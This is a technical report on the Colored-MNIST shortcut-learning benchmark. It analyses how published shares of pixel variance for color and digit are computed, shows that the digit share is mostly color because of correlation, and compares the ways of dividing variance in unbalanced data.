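# Color and digit in Colored-MNIST: what shares of variance say about shortcut learning

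## What is Colored-MNIST, and what makes color a shortcut?

Colored-MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits colored red or green. Researchers use it to study shortcut learning, the tendency of models to rely on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 grayscale images of digits written by American Census Bureau employees and high school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and the usual split is 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

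A classifier here is a function, nearly always a small neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs on the training images are close to the supplied labels. The test images are not used in training, so accuracy on them measures how well the classifier labels new images.

Plain MNIST has ten labels, one for each digit. Most versions of Colored-MNIST have only two, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. This grouping is arbitrary. Any stroke that 0 and 1 share, for example, also appears in some digit from 5 to 9, so a classifier more or less has to learn the ten shapes and which group each belongs to. Predicting the label from color is much easier, because the data set's creator chooses each digit's color so that it usually matches the label.

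### How to tint a digit

A gray MNIST image is a grid of brightness values, from 0 for the black background to 255 for the brightest ink. A color image has one such grid, or channel, for each primary color. Copying the gray grid into the red channel and leaving the green channel at zero makes the digit red, and doing the reverse makes it green.

A pixel in the middle of a stroke, with brightness 200, becomes (200, 0) in the red version of the image and (0, 200) in the green version, where the first number is the red value and the second is the green. A background pixel is (0, 0) in both, so only the ink is tinted. If g is the gray image written as a list of numbers, the red image is (g, 0) and the green image is (0, g).

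*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) gives a formula for the coloring step, with a third channel for blue that is always zero, and notes that the finished image carries exactly the same information as the gray shape plus the color. The images can be smaller than MNIST's own. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the network in the original experiment took 2 × 14 × 14 inputs, or 392 numbers per image.

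With this construction, swapping the two color channels turns a red 7 into a green 7 and leaves every stroke in place. Because the swap changes only the color, we can speak precisely about *reliance*, which is how far a trained classifier's output changes when one feature changes and the rest of the image stays the same. The digit can't be changed as cleanly, since no simple edit turns a 3 into an 8 without also changing the amount and position of the ink.

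### Shortcut and core features

The *core feature* is the property that defines the task, here whether the digit is 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A *shortcut feature*, here the color, predicts the label in the training data but does not define the task. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes shortcut features as having a strong correlation with the true label that does not generalize. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) borrows a definition that also requires the feature to be easy to represent. Color meets this requirement because it can be identified by summing the red and green channels separately and checking which total is above zero.

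Color is a shortcut only when its link to the label doesn't hold outside the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes variants in which the images look the same, but the link between color and label is stable and the digit is the unreliable cue.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), whose variance figures prompted this report's question, defines a shortcut more formally, using pairs of images. In the first kind of pair, the images differ in color but belong to the same digit group, so their correct labels match. A pair scores 0 if the classifier gives both images the same answer and −1 if it does not, and S(color) is the average score. In the second kind, the images share a color but belong to different digit groups, so their correct labels differ. A pair scores 0 if the classifier's answers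 differ and +1 if they match, and S(digit) is the average score. Color is a shortcut relative to the digit, for this classifier, if S(color) is lower than S(digit), and the "shortcut bias" is half the gap between them.

The bias is 1 for a classifier that uses only color, which scores −1 on the first set of pairs and +1 on the second. It is 0 for a classifier that always gets the digit group right, which scores 0 on both sets.

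Under this definition, whether color is a shortcut depends entirely on the answers a trained model gives, not on the variance of the pixels. Li and colleagues prove that, wherever a core feature exists, any classifier that is right sometimes but not always has some shortcut relative to that feature. The size of the bias therefore matters more than whether a shortcut exists.

### Match rate, conflict images and r

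The *match rate* is the fraction of images whose color agrees with their label. In the data of Li and colleagues, 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of the digits from 5 to 9 are green, so the match rate is 90%. The remaining 10% are *conflict images*, in which color and digit indicate different labels, such as a red 7 or a green 2. At this rate, a training set of 60,000 images would contain about 6,000 of them. Conflict images are useful for testing whether a classifier relies on color or digit, because in all other images both indicate the same label.

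The *color-digit correlation*, r, expresses the same overlap on a different scale. Code red as +1 and green as −1, and code the digit group as +1 for 0 to 4 and −1 for 5 to 9. Multiply the two codes for each image. The product is +1 when color and digit agree and −1 when they conflict, so with correct labels and a match rate of 90% the average product is

0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

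If both codes split the images evenly, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the average product is the ordinary correlation coefficient, r. MNIST's two digit groups are slightly unequal (about 51% to 49%), but the effect on r is negligible, so r = 0.8. A match rate of 50% gives r = 0, as it should when color is unrelated to the digit, and a match rate of 100% gives r = 1.

The match rate is easily confused with the correlation, including in published papers. Li and colleagues report a "spurious-correlation strength of 0.9", but 0.9 is the match rate and the correlation is 0.8. Lim and colleagues define the "predictability" of a feature as the average product of the feature and the label, both coded as ±1. That formula gives 0.90 for their 95% match rate, but they list 0.950 for Colored-MNIST, which is again the match rate. The confusion makes little difference in either paper, but it matters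 for anyone who puts the number into a formula that expects a correlation.

### The versions in use

"Colored-MNIST" is the name of a family of data sets, and results from one member do not automatically carry over to another. The best-known version comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a paper that proposed a training method meant to ignore unstable cues. Their recipe has three steps:

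1. Give the image a preliminary label from its digit, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the classifier trains on.
3. Choose the color from the final label, with a fixed chance of a mismatch.

The chance that color and label do not match is 20% in one training set and 10% in another. In the test set it is 90%, which reverses the usual link between them. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) keeps the flipped labels but uses a single training set in which color and label match 90% of the time.

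Color is assigned from the final label, after the random flip, so color and digit are less correlated than the match rate suggests. In the 90% training set, color agrees with the digit group when neither the label nor the color is flipped (0.75 × 0.9) or when both are (0.25 × 0.1). That adds up to 70% of images, so r is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The same calculation for the 80% set gives 65% and r = 0.3.

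Both 2026 papers drop the flipping step, so every label is correct. Li and colleagues match color to the label 90% of the time. Lim and colleagues match them 95% of the time in training and 50% in the test set, where color therefore carries no information about the label. In Hong and colleagues' version, color matches the label in every training image and is reversed in every test image. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) keeps all ten digits as separate classes. It gives each digit its own mean color in training, with some random variation, and assigns colors at random in the test set.

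| Version | Labels flipped | Match rate in training | Match rate in test | r in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, first training set | 25% | 80% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, second training set | 25% | 90% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Li and colleagues | none | 90% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Lim and colleagues | none | 95% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | none | 100% | 0% | 1 |
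| Kehrenberg and colleagues, ten colors | none | 100% | random | one color per digit |

The match rates in the table compare color with the label the classifier trains on, and r compares color with the digit group.

### Why the version matters

How surprising it is for a classifier trained on one of these sets to follow color depends on whether the labels went through the flipping step.

In 1,000 images from the 90% training set of Arjovsky and colleagues, the digit gives the right label for 750 and color gives it for 900. Yang and colleagues point out that no classifier that looks only at the digit can beat 75%. Color and digit disagree on 300 of the images, the conflict images, and color is right on 225 of these and the digit on 75. Even the best possible classifier based on color and digit group would therefore follow color whenever the two disagree. The same is true in the 80% set, where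 color is right on 200 conflict images per 1,000 and the digit on 150. Short of memorizing individual images, following color is the best way to fit this training data. Arjovsky and colleagues say they built the task so that any method that only minimizes training error will tend to exploit color. A network that follows color here is fitting the data as it was trained to, so its behavior is no evidence that it has a special bias toward color.

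With clean labels, the digit is instead the better predictor. Out of 1,000 images at a 90% match, color is right on 900 and the digit is right on all 1,000, including the 100 where the two conflict. If a network trained on this data still relies on color, predictive power cannot be the reason. Some other property of color must explain it, such as how easily the network can learn it or how much of the pixel variation it accounts for. This makes the clean-label versions the better test of any claim about pixel variance.

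When color and label are completely correlated in the training data, there are no conflict images, and a pure color rule and a pure digit rule fit equally well. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that a model cannot distinguish the two rules from its training loss alone, and they expect it to learn color as the "path of least resistance". The network's inductive biases determine which rule it learns, so this setup is a sensitive test of which feature a network picks up when both are equally predictive. It cannot show what happens when some training images contradict the shortcut, as one in ten do in the data of Li and colleagues.

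They attribute 25.43% of the pixel variance to color and 16.61% to the digit group, and they argue that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. In their data, however, the digit is the better predictor. The question is whether color, which accounts for more of the pixel variance, also determines the classifier's answers.

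## How are the color and digit shares of variance calculated?

Li and colleagues calculated their two percentages with analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among possible causes. In a farm trial, for example, each plot might get one of two fertilizers and one of two amounts of water. The method splits the variation in yield into parts for fertilizer, water, and particular combinations of the two, plus a remainder. In Colored-MNIST, the measurements are whole images, and color and digit group replace fertilizer and water.

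### Total variance and centroids

A yield is one number, but an image is many. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) flattens each gray MNIST image into a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. A red-and-green image becomes a list of 1,568 numbers, the red channel followed by the green. (A blue channel that is always zero would add nothing, since it never varies.)

Averaging all the images, position by position, gives the overall mean image, μ. The squared distance between an image and μ is the sum of the squares of their 1,568 differences. Adding up the squared distances for all images gives the total sum of squares, and dividing that by the number of images gives the total variance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) defines total variance as the sum of the variances of the separate coordinates, which gives the same number. A corner pixel that is black in every image contributes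 nothing to the total variance, while a pixel near the middle that is bright in some images and dark in others contributes a lot.

The *centroid* of a group is the pixel-by-pixel average of its images. The red centroid, for example, is the average of every red digit and looks like a red smudge. If the red and green centroids are far apart, color accounts for a lot of the variation.

The between-group sum of squares is the squared distance from each group's centroid to μ, multiplied by the number of images in the group and added up over all groups. Dividing it by the total sum of squares gives the *between-group share*. The share is 0% if all the centroids coincide and 100% if the images within each group are identical.

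### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixels, left and right. A low digit (0 to 4) has brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and a high digit (5 to 9) has 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Making a red version and a green version of each gives four images, one for each combination of color and digit group. Each combination is called a *cell*.

| Image | Red channel (left, right) | Green channel (left, right) | Squared distance from the mean |
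|---|---|---|---|
| Red, low | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 6 |
| Red, high | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 6 |
| Green, low | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 6 |
| Green, high | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 6 |

The mean image is (1, 1, 1, 1). The first image differs from it by (2, 0, −1, −1), and the squares of these differences add up to 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6. The other three images also give 6 each, so the total sum of squares is 24.

The red centroid is (2, 2, 0, 0). It differs from the mean by (1, 1, −1, −1), so its squared distance from the mean is 4. The green centroid is the same distance from the mean in the opposite direction. Each color has two images, so the color part is 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16.

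The centroid of the low digits is (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). It differs from the mean by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so its squared distance from the mean is 1. The squared distance for the high digits is also 1, so the digit part is 4.

The interaction part measures how far the images are from what they would be if color and digit simply added up. For the red low image, the mean plus the color difference plus the digit difference is (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5). The actual image is (3, 1, 0, 0), so the gap is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 1. The squared length is the same for all four cells, so the interaction part is 4. The interaction exists because changing the digit moves ink within the red channel of a red image but within the green channel of a green one.

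The three parts add up to the total, 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, because each cell holds a single image and so has no variation inside it.

To add variation in handwriting, we can replace each image with two versions, one with the inked left pixel brighter by 1 and one with it dimmer by 1. This doesn't move the centroids. With eight images instead of four, the color, digit and interaction parts double to 32, 8 and 8. Each image is now a squared distance of 1 from the centroid of its cell, which adds a within-cell part of 8 and brings the total to 56. Color's share drops from 67% to 57% even though the colors haven't changed, because a share of variance also depends on everything else that varies in the images.

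### Equation 13

Li and colleagues write the same split, for the full data set, as their equation 13:

Σ |X − μ|² = Σ N(c) |μ(c) − μ|² + Σ N(d) |μ(d) − μ|² + Σ N(c,d) |μ(c,d) − μ(c) − μ(d) + μ|² + Σ |X − μ(c,d)|²

X is an image, c is a color, and d is a digit group. N is the number of images in a group, and μ followed by brackets is the centroid of that group. The left side is the total sum of squares. The terms on the right are the color, digit, interaction and within-cell parts from the example, in that order:

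- The color term measures how far the red and green centroids are from the overall mean.
- The digit term does the same for the centroids of the two digit groups.
- The interaction term measures how far each of the four cell centroids is from where it would be if the color and digit differences simply added up.
- The within-cell term collects the differences between individual images and the centroid of their own cell.

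The equation works like Pythagoras' theorem. Each image's difference from the mean is always the sum of four pieces, one for each term. Summed over all images, the squares of the pieces add up to the squared differences only if the pieces are at right angles to each other. They always are when the four cells have equal numbers of images, as in the example, but not when color and digit are correlated.

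In the clean-label data with a 90% match rate, the color term was 25.43% of the total sum of squares and the digit term was 16.61%.

Li and colleagues use the two percentages to support their claim that networks learn the highest-variance features first. In their account, cues such as color or background dominate the variance of the data set and so become a main source of shortcut bias early in training. Computing the percentages requires no network, so they are relevant only to the part of this account about the data.

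### The plot of principal components

Li and colleagues also plotted the images using principal components, the directions in which a data set varies most. A direction is a list of weights, one for each pixel. An image's score along a direction is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by the weight for that pixel. The first principal component is the direction of length 1 whose scores have the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Mathematics of Data Science* first subtracts the mean digit from every image, so that the first component is the direction of greatest variance.

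The calculation uses only the pixels, without the labels or any record of which images are red. The total variance is the same whether it is computed from the pixels or from the images' scores on all the components, so we can speak of one component's share of it.

Two scores per image are enough to plot the data set in two dimensions, with one dot for each image. In the plot of the raw images, Li and colleagues found that the first two components largely preserve the color information.

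Colored-MNIST has only two color centroids, so the entire color term, 25.43% of the variance, lies along the line between them. The first principal component must therefore carry at least 25.43%, since by definition no direction carries more variance than it does. Gray MNIST has no direction nearly as strong. *Principal components analysis (PCA)*, a worked example on 10,000 gray images, gives variances of 5.16 and 3.77 for the first two components, which together make up 16.94% of the total, so the first alone accounts for about 9.8%.

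The plot and the percentage both reflect the large distance between the red and green centroids, so the plot adds little independent support for the claim about learning.

### Where the 25% comes from

A few published statistics of gray MNIST are enough to calculate the distance between the color centroids. Let g be a gray image, m the average gray image, and |g|² the sum of g's squared pixel values. Suppose half the images in each digit group are red and half are green.

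The red centroid is then (m, 0), the green centroid is (0, m), and the overall mean is (m/2, m/2). The red centroid differs from the mean by (m/2, −m/2), whose squared length is |m|²/4 + |m|²/4 = |m|²/2. The green centroid is equally far from the mean, so color contributes |m|²/2 per image.

For the total variance, a lemma in *Embrace the Gap* (2022) is useful: the average squared length of a set of vectors equals their total variance plus the squared length of their mean. Tinting puts the ink in one channel and leaves its brightness alone, so a colored image has the same squared length as the gray original. On average this is E|g|², where E stands for the average over all images. The squared length of the mean image (m/2, m/2) is |m|²/2. Subtracting gives a total variance of E|g|² − |m|²/2, and therefore

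color share = (|m|²/2) / (E|g|² − |m|²/2).

The calculation needs only the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values and the total variance of the gray images. Code in a forum thread titled *MNIST mean and std* computes a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 from the 60,000 training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) reports nearly the same values for a sample of 5,000 images, 33.60 and 78.85 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.132 and 0.309 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half the pixels in that sample are completely black. The total variance can be calculated from the two principal components above. If their sum, 5.16 + 3.77 = 8.93, is 16.94% of the total, the total is about 52.7.

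The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The average squared pixel value is 0.1307² + 0.3081² = 0.1120. With 784 pixels, E|g|² is 784 × 0.1120, or about 87.8.
2. By the lemma, |m|² is 87.8 − 52.7, or about 35.1. Half of that is 17.5.
3. The total variance of the colored images is 87.8 − 17.5, or about 70.3.
4. The color share is 17.5 / 70.3, or about 25%.

The total variance of the gray images is 52.7, rather than the roughly 74.4 given by 784 × 0.3081². The standard deviation of 0.3081 is calculated over all the pixels of all the images pooled together, so it includes the difference between the bright middle of the average image and its black edges. That difference is the same in every image, so it isn't variation between images, and it accounts for the gap between the two totals.

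The result is within half a percentage point of the 25.43% that Li and colleagues measured. The two figures should differ somewhat because the calculation assumes that color is unrelated to digit. In their data, most red images show low digits and most green images show high ones, so the color centroids differ slightly in shape as well as channel, which moves them a little further apart.

### Ink and channels

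The color share depends only on the ratio |m|²/E|g|², which is the squared length of the average gray image divided by the average squared length of a gray image. The formula doesn't use labels. The ratio is high when the ink tends to fall in the same places from one image to the next. If every gray image were identical, the ratio would be 1 and the color share would be 100%. Both would be close to 0% if the digits were scattered so widely that they hardly ever overlapped. For MNIST, whose digits sit in the middle of the frame, the ratio is 0.40. Making every image brighter or darker by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, because the factor cancels.

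However, the color share depends heavily on the choice of tint. Suppose the "red" images also had the digit at half brightness in the green channel, making them orange, and the "green" images had it at half brightness in the red channel, making them lime. The color centroids would be half as far apart, so color's contribution to the variance would fall by three quarters, from 17.5 to 4.4. The total variance happens to stay at about 70.3, so the color share would drop to 6%, even though orange and lime would predict the label exactly as well as red and green.

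Coloring the background instead of the digit raises the color share to about 85% under the same formula, because most of an MNIST image is background. To produce black digits on a red or green background, each gray pixel value g becomes 1 − g before tinting. The digits, labels and match rate are unchanged.

So the 25% mostly reflects how much ink a digit has, how consistently it falls in the same place, and which channel holds it. These properties come from how the images were made. They could still matter to a network, since its input is pixel values, but the percentage alone doesn't show that they do.

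### Most of the variance is inside the cells

Color accounts for a quarter of the variance, which is a lot for a single direction. In evenly colored MNIST, half the variance of any gray pattern is in the sum of the two channels and half is in their difference. Since the strongest gray component has a variance of 5.16, no principal component after the first can have a variance above about 2.6, which is less than 4% of the total of 70.3. If "dominate" means that color is by far the strongest single direction in the data, Li and colleagues are right.

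Color and digit group together account for less than half of the variance. Inside a cell the color is fixed and one channel is blank, so the images differ from each other just as gray images of the same digit group do. The within-cell variance is therefore the gray total of 52.7 minus the part due to the difference between the average low digit and the average high digit. That difference lies along one direction, and no direction in gray MNIST has a variance above 5.2, so the within-cell variance is between 47.5 and 52.7, or roughly 68% to 75% of the variance of the colored images.

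Some of the within-cell variance comes from differences in handwriting, such as slant, stroke thickness, size, and whether a 2 has a loop. The rest comes from the five different digits in each group. A 0 is a ring with an empty middle and a 1 is a stroke straight through the middle, so their ink overlaps very little. But both are low digits, so a red 0 and a red 1 are in the same cell. Equation 13 counts the entire difference between them as within-cell variance, even though a classifier has to recognize both shapes to get the digit group right.

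In evenly colored data, the digit term would therefore measure only the distance between the averages of the two sets of five shapes. In Li and colleagues' data, where color and digit are correlated, it also includes some of the variance due to color.

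## How much of the digit share is really color?

Nearly all of the digit share is color. Li and colleagues colored 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green, so the average low digit is mainly red and the average high digit is mainly green. The digit term measures how far apart those two averages are, and about 16.0 of its 16.61 percentage points come from color.

### Sorting by digit also sorts by color

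The two-pixel images from the earlier example show how this happens. With equal numbers of all four images, the centroid of the low digits was a squared distance of 1 from the mean, and the digit share was 4/24, or 17%. Now keep the same four images but change how many copies there are of each: nine red low digits for every green one, and nine green high digits for every red one. The low centroid becomes

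0.9 × (3, 1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 3, 1) = (2.7, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1).

The high centroid is (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 2.7), and the overall mean is halfway between the two centroids, at (1.4, 0.6, 0.6, 1.4). The low centroid differs from the mean by (1.3, 0.3, −0.3, −1.3), which has a squared length of 3.56 instead of 1. The total variance per image drops from 6 to 5.36, so the digit share is now 3.56/5.36, or 66%. That is almost four times its earlier value, although the shapes haven't changed.

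### Solving for the separate effects

The *separate effect* of a feature is the variance it would account for if color and digit were uncorrelated, as a share of the total. We write A for the separate effect of color and B for that of the digit group. We can recover both from the two published percentages.

Let a be the step from the overall mean to the average red image when each color has equal numbers of low and high digits. The step to the average green image is then −a. Similarly, let b be the step to the average low-digit image, so that −b is the step to the average high-digit image. A and B are the squared lengths of a and b, each divided by the total variance.

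In the correlated data, 90% of the red images are low digits and 10% are high digits. Each low digit pulls the red centroid by b and each high digit pulls it by −b, so the centroid moves by an extra (0.9 − 0.1)b = 0.8b. It ends up at a + 0.8b from the mean. By the same reasoning, the low-digit centroid ends up at b + 0.8a. The 0.8 is the color-digit correlation, r. (The interaction between color and digit shifts these centroids and the overall mean by the same amount, so it drops out.)

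With two-channel tinting, a and b are at right angles. The step a has opposite signs in the two channels, while b has the same pattern in both, so when we multiply them pixel by pixel and add up the products, the two channels cancel. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

color share = A + r²B

digit share = B + r²A.

With r = 0.8, r² is 0.64, and the published figures give two equations:

1. A + 0.64B = 25.43
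2. B + 0.64A = 16.61

Multiplying the first equation by 0.64 and subtracting it from the second leaves 0.5904B = 0.335, so B is about 0.6% and A is about 25.1%. Of the 16.61% digit share, 0.6 points therefore come from the digit group and 0.64 × 25.1 = 16.0 points come from color.

Li and colleagues do not make this correction. The values of A and B depend on three assumptions: that the two digit groups are equal in size, that r is 0.8, and that the tint puts all the ink in one channel. The first is nearly true of MNIST. The third is consistent with the color share of about 25% that we calculated for that tint from the statistics of gray MNIST.

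The value of r matters more, because B is the small difference between two large numbers. If Li and colleagues drew each image's color at random with a 90% chance of a match, r in a set of 60,000 images would probably be between 0.795 and 0.805. Over that range, B varies from 0.2% to 0.9%, while A stays close to 25%. B also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on r, because in evenly colored MNIST no direction at right angles to color has as much as 4% of the variance.

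The published digit figure depends little on the digits themselves. If we flipped a coin for each image, then tinted 90% of the "heads" images red and 90% of the "tails" images green, the coin would have nothing to do with the shapes. Grouping the images by coin flip would still give a share of about 16%, because the heads images would be mostly red.

### The gap between color and digit

Subtracting one formula from the other gives

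color share − digit share = (1 − r²)(A − B).

The published gap is 25.43 − 16.61 = 8.82 points. Dividing by 0.36 gives a gap of 24.5 points between the separate effects, almost three times as large. This holds even if a and b are not at right angles, as might happen with another tint, because any overlap between them would add the same amount to both shares and cancel in the subtraction.

The formulas also predict what equation 13 would give for the same images at other correlations:

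| r | Example with this correlation | Color share | Digit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | colors assigned at random | 25.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | Arjovsky and colleagues, 90% training set | 25.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | Li and colleagues | 25.4% | 16.6% |
| 0.9 | Lim and colleagues | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| 1 | Hong and colleagues | 25.6% | 25.6% |

The color share barely moves, while the digit share rises from almost nothing to equal it. At r = 1 the two shares must be equal, because the red images and the low digits are the same images. The rows for 0.4 and 0.8 both have a match rate of 90% and differ only because of Arjovsky and colleagues' flipped labels. A small gap between the published shares could therefore mean either that color has little effect on the pixels or that color and digit are highly correlated.

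### Why the four terms add up to 133%

In general, the four terms of equation 13 add up to the total sum of squares only if the cell sizes are proportional, meaning that the fraction of red images is the same in both digit groups. In Li and colleagues' data, that fraction is 90% in one group and 10% in the other.

Statisticians call such data unbalanced, and the problem is well known. McFarquhar (2016), in *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data*, gives the same equation for a single measurement and warns that the parts no longer add up to the total when the data are unbalanced. In a small example from the paper, the parts add up to 38.29, which is 8% more than the total of 35.43.

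The excess is much larger in Colored-MNIST. Li and colleagues published the first two terms, and we can calculate the other two from A and B:

| Term in equation 13 | Formula | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Color | A + r²B | 25.4% |
| Digit | B + r²A | 16.6% |
| Interaction | r²(A + B) + (1 − r²)B | 16.6% |
| Within cells | 100% − A − B − (1 − r²)B | 74.2% |
| Sum | | 132.8% |

The interaction formula has the last B because, with two-channel tinting, the interaction's separate effect is as large as the digit group's. The two effects were also equal in the two-pixel example.

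The interaction term is large because subtracting both the color step and the digit step from a cell's centroid removes their overlap twice. For the red low digits, the color step is a + 0.8b and the digit step is b + 0.8a. Together they subtract 1.8a + 1.8b instead of a + b. The surplus of 0.8a + 0.8b ends up in the interaction term with its sign reversed. Of the term's 16.6 points, 16.4 come from this kind of surplus and 0.2 from a real interaction between color and digit.

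The missing pieces of equation 13 are *cross terms*. Squaring a sum produces the square of each part plus twice the product of each pair of parts, just as (x + y)² is x² + y² + 2xy. In balanced data the products average to zero. Here three of them do not:

- Color and digit: +32.8 points
- Color and interaction: −32.8 points
- Digit and interaction: −32.8 points

The cross terms sum to −32.8 percentage points, which brings the total from 132.8% down to 100%. The within-cell part has no cross terms because the differences from a cell's centroid average to zero inside each cell.

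*From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "double-counting" in data with many measurements per sample, such as the pixels of an image. In its example, which uses 112 chemical measurements of breast cancer patients' blood, the shares add up to 101.1%. Camacho and colleagues consider this excess too small to need correcting, but they warn that the estimates become less reliable as the double-counting grows.

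Their own method estimates the steps a and b together by regression and then squares each one. For Colored-MNIST, this would directly give separate effects of 25.1% for color and 0.6% for the digit group. Adding the interaction and the within-cell part would bring the total to about 100.4%.

The two published percentages are still calculated correctly. As McFarquhar explains, each single-factor term is what we would get if that factor were the only one in the analysis. One percentage is therefore for color alone and the other for digit group alone, so they can't be added together or treated as parts of the same 100%.

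### Entering one feature before the other

Statisticians have several ways of dividing the variance when factors are correlated. All of them start from the variance that color and digit group account for together, leaving out the interaction. In Li and colleagues' data this is A + B, or 25.6%. The methods differ in how they divide it:

| Method | Color | Digit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
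| Each feature alone (published) | 25.4% | 16.6% | How much does a feature tell us about the pixels if we don't know the other? |
| Color first | 25.4% | 0.2% | What does the digit group add once we know the color? |
| Digit first | 9.0% | 16.6% | What does color add once we know the digit group? |
| Unique parts | 9.0% | 0.2% | What does each feature add to the other? |
| Average over both orders | 17.2% | 8.4% | How can we divide the joint total if both features get equal credit for what they share? |
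| Separate effects | 25.1% | 0.6% | What would each account for if the two were uncorrelated? |

The two rows with an order show *Type I*, or sequential, sums of squares. The first feature is credited with all the variance it can account for by itself, and the second with only what it adds. With color first, color accounts for 25.4 points and the digit group adds 0.2. With the digit group first, the digit group accounts for 16.6 points and color adds 9.0. In both orders, the interaction adds 0.2 points and variation within cells adds 74.2, for a total of 100%.

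The order in which variables enter the analysis can change a study's conclusion. Hector, von Felten and Schmid (2010), in *Analysis of variance with unbalanced data*, use an invented experiment with 11 plants of different initial sizes, some of which had their neighbors removed. Removing neighbors accounts for 0.6% of the variation in final size if it enters first, but 10.5% if it enters after initial size. Hector et al. advise choosing the order to suit the purpose of the analysis. Here they put initial size first because they want to measure the effect of the treatment after allowing for differences in size.

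Li and colleagues want to compare color with digit as rival cues, and for that purpose a difference in tint should count as color, whatever led to it. Putting the digit first is still a reasonable way to describe how Colored-MNIST was made, since the digit exists before anyone chooses its color. In that order, 16.6% is the total effect of the digit group on the pixels, including its effect through the choice of color.

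### Unique and shared variance

We can avoid choosing an order by giving each feature only what it adds to the other. These *unique* parts are 9.0 points for color and 0.2 for the digit group. The remaining 16.4 points of the joint 25.6 are *shared*. Either feature could account for them, so we assign them to neither. Ecologists do the same with whole tables of measurements. *Metacommunity structuring in stream networks*, for example, divides the variation in a table of species into a part due only to the environment, a part due only to location, a shared part and a remainder.

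In analysis of variance, the unique parts are called *Type II* sums of squares. *Type III* sums of squares also adjust each feature for the interaction. Type III became known through publications from the software company SAS in the 1970s, according to *Deconstructing Type III* (2017), and statisticians have argued about it ever since. Its defenders like that the hypotheses it tests do not depend on the number of observations in each cell. Critics object that it tests a factor's average effect even when that effect changes with the level of the other factor and the average may mean little. McFarquhar favors Type II but adds that none of the types is wrong, because they test different hypotheses.

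Types II and III give the same values here, 9.0% and 0.2%. The cells hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the images, and this symmetry makes the interaction uncorrelated with both color and digit group.

Neither type gives a complete account of the variance. The unique parts, the interaction and the within-cell part add up to only 83.6%, because they leave out the shared 16.4 points. The sum can also exceed the total. In the plant example of Hector and colleagues, the adjusted parts add up to 6,195 against a total of 5,641, which makes the shared part negative. Shared variance therefore isn't always a quantity that two features have in common, like the overlap of two circles.

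The unique part of color is well below its separate effect because we can already guess the color correctly 90% of the time from the digit group, so color adds little information. The unique parts are (1 − r²)A and (1 − r²)B, and both go to zero as r approaches 1. The 9.0% is therefore a poor measure of how much color changes an image, but the ratio of the two unique parts is still A to B. Color's part is roughly 40 times as large as the digit's, although the true ratio could be below 30 or above 100 because B is uncertain.

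### Averaging over orders

Another solution is to average each group's share over both orders. Color gets 25.4 points if it goes first and 9.0 if it goes second, for an average of 17.2. The digit group gets 16.6 points if it goes first and 0.2 if it goes second, for an average of 8.4. The two averages add up to the joint 25.6%.

Statisticians call this the LMG method, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in 1980. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) points out that they had implicitly proposed using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that with two features, this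 means splitting the shared part equally.

An equal split gives too much credit to a feature that has almost no effect of its own. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the example y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, in which x₃ hardly affects y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If all three inputs have a variance of 1 and x₂ is independent of the others, averaging over orders assigns x₃ about a fifth of the variance of y. The digit group is in nearly the same position as x₃, since 8.2 of its 8.4 points are its half of the shared part, which is almost entirely color.

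Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that giving shared credit to a stand-in is not an error, and they recommend Shapley values when several correlated measurements capture the same underlying thing. Two anxiety questionnaires would be an example. Color and digit group are different things, correlated only because someone chose the colors that way, so there is little reason to split the credit between them.

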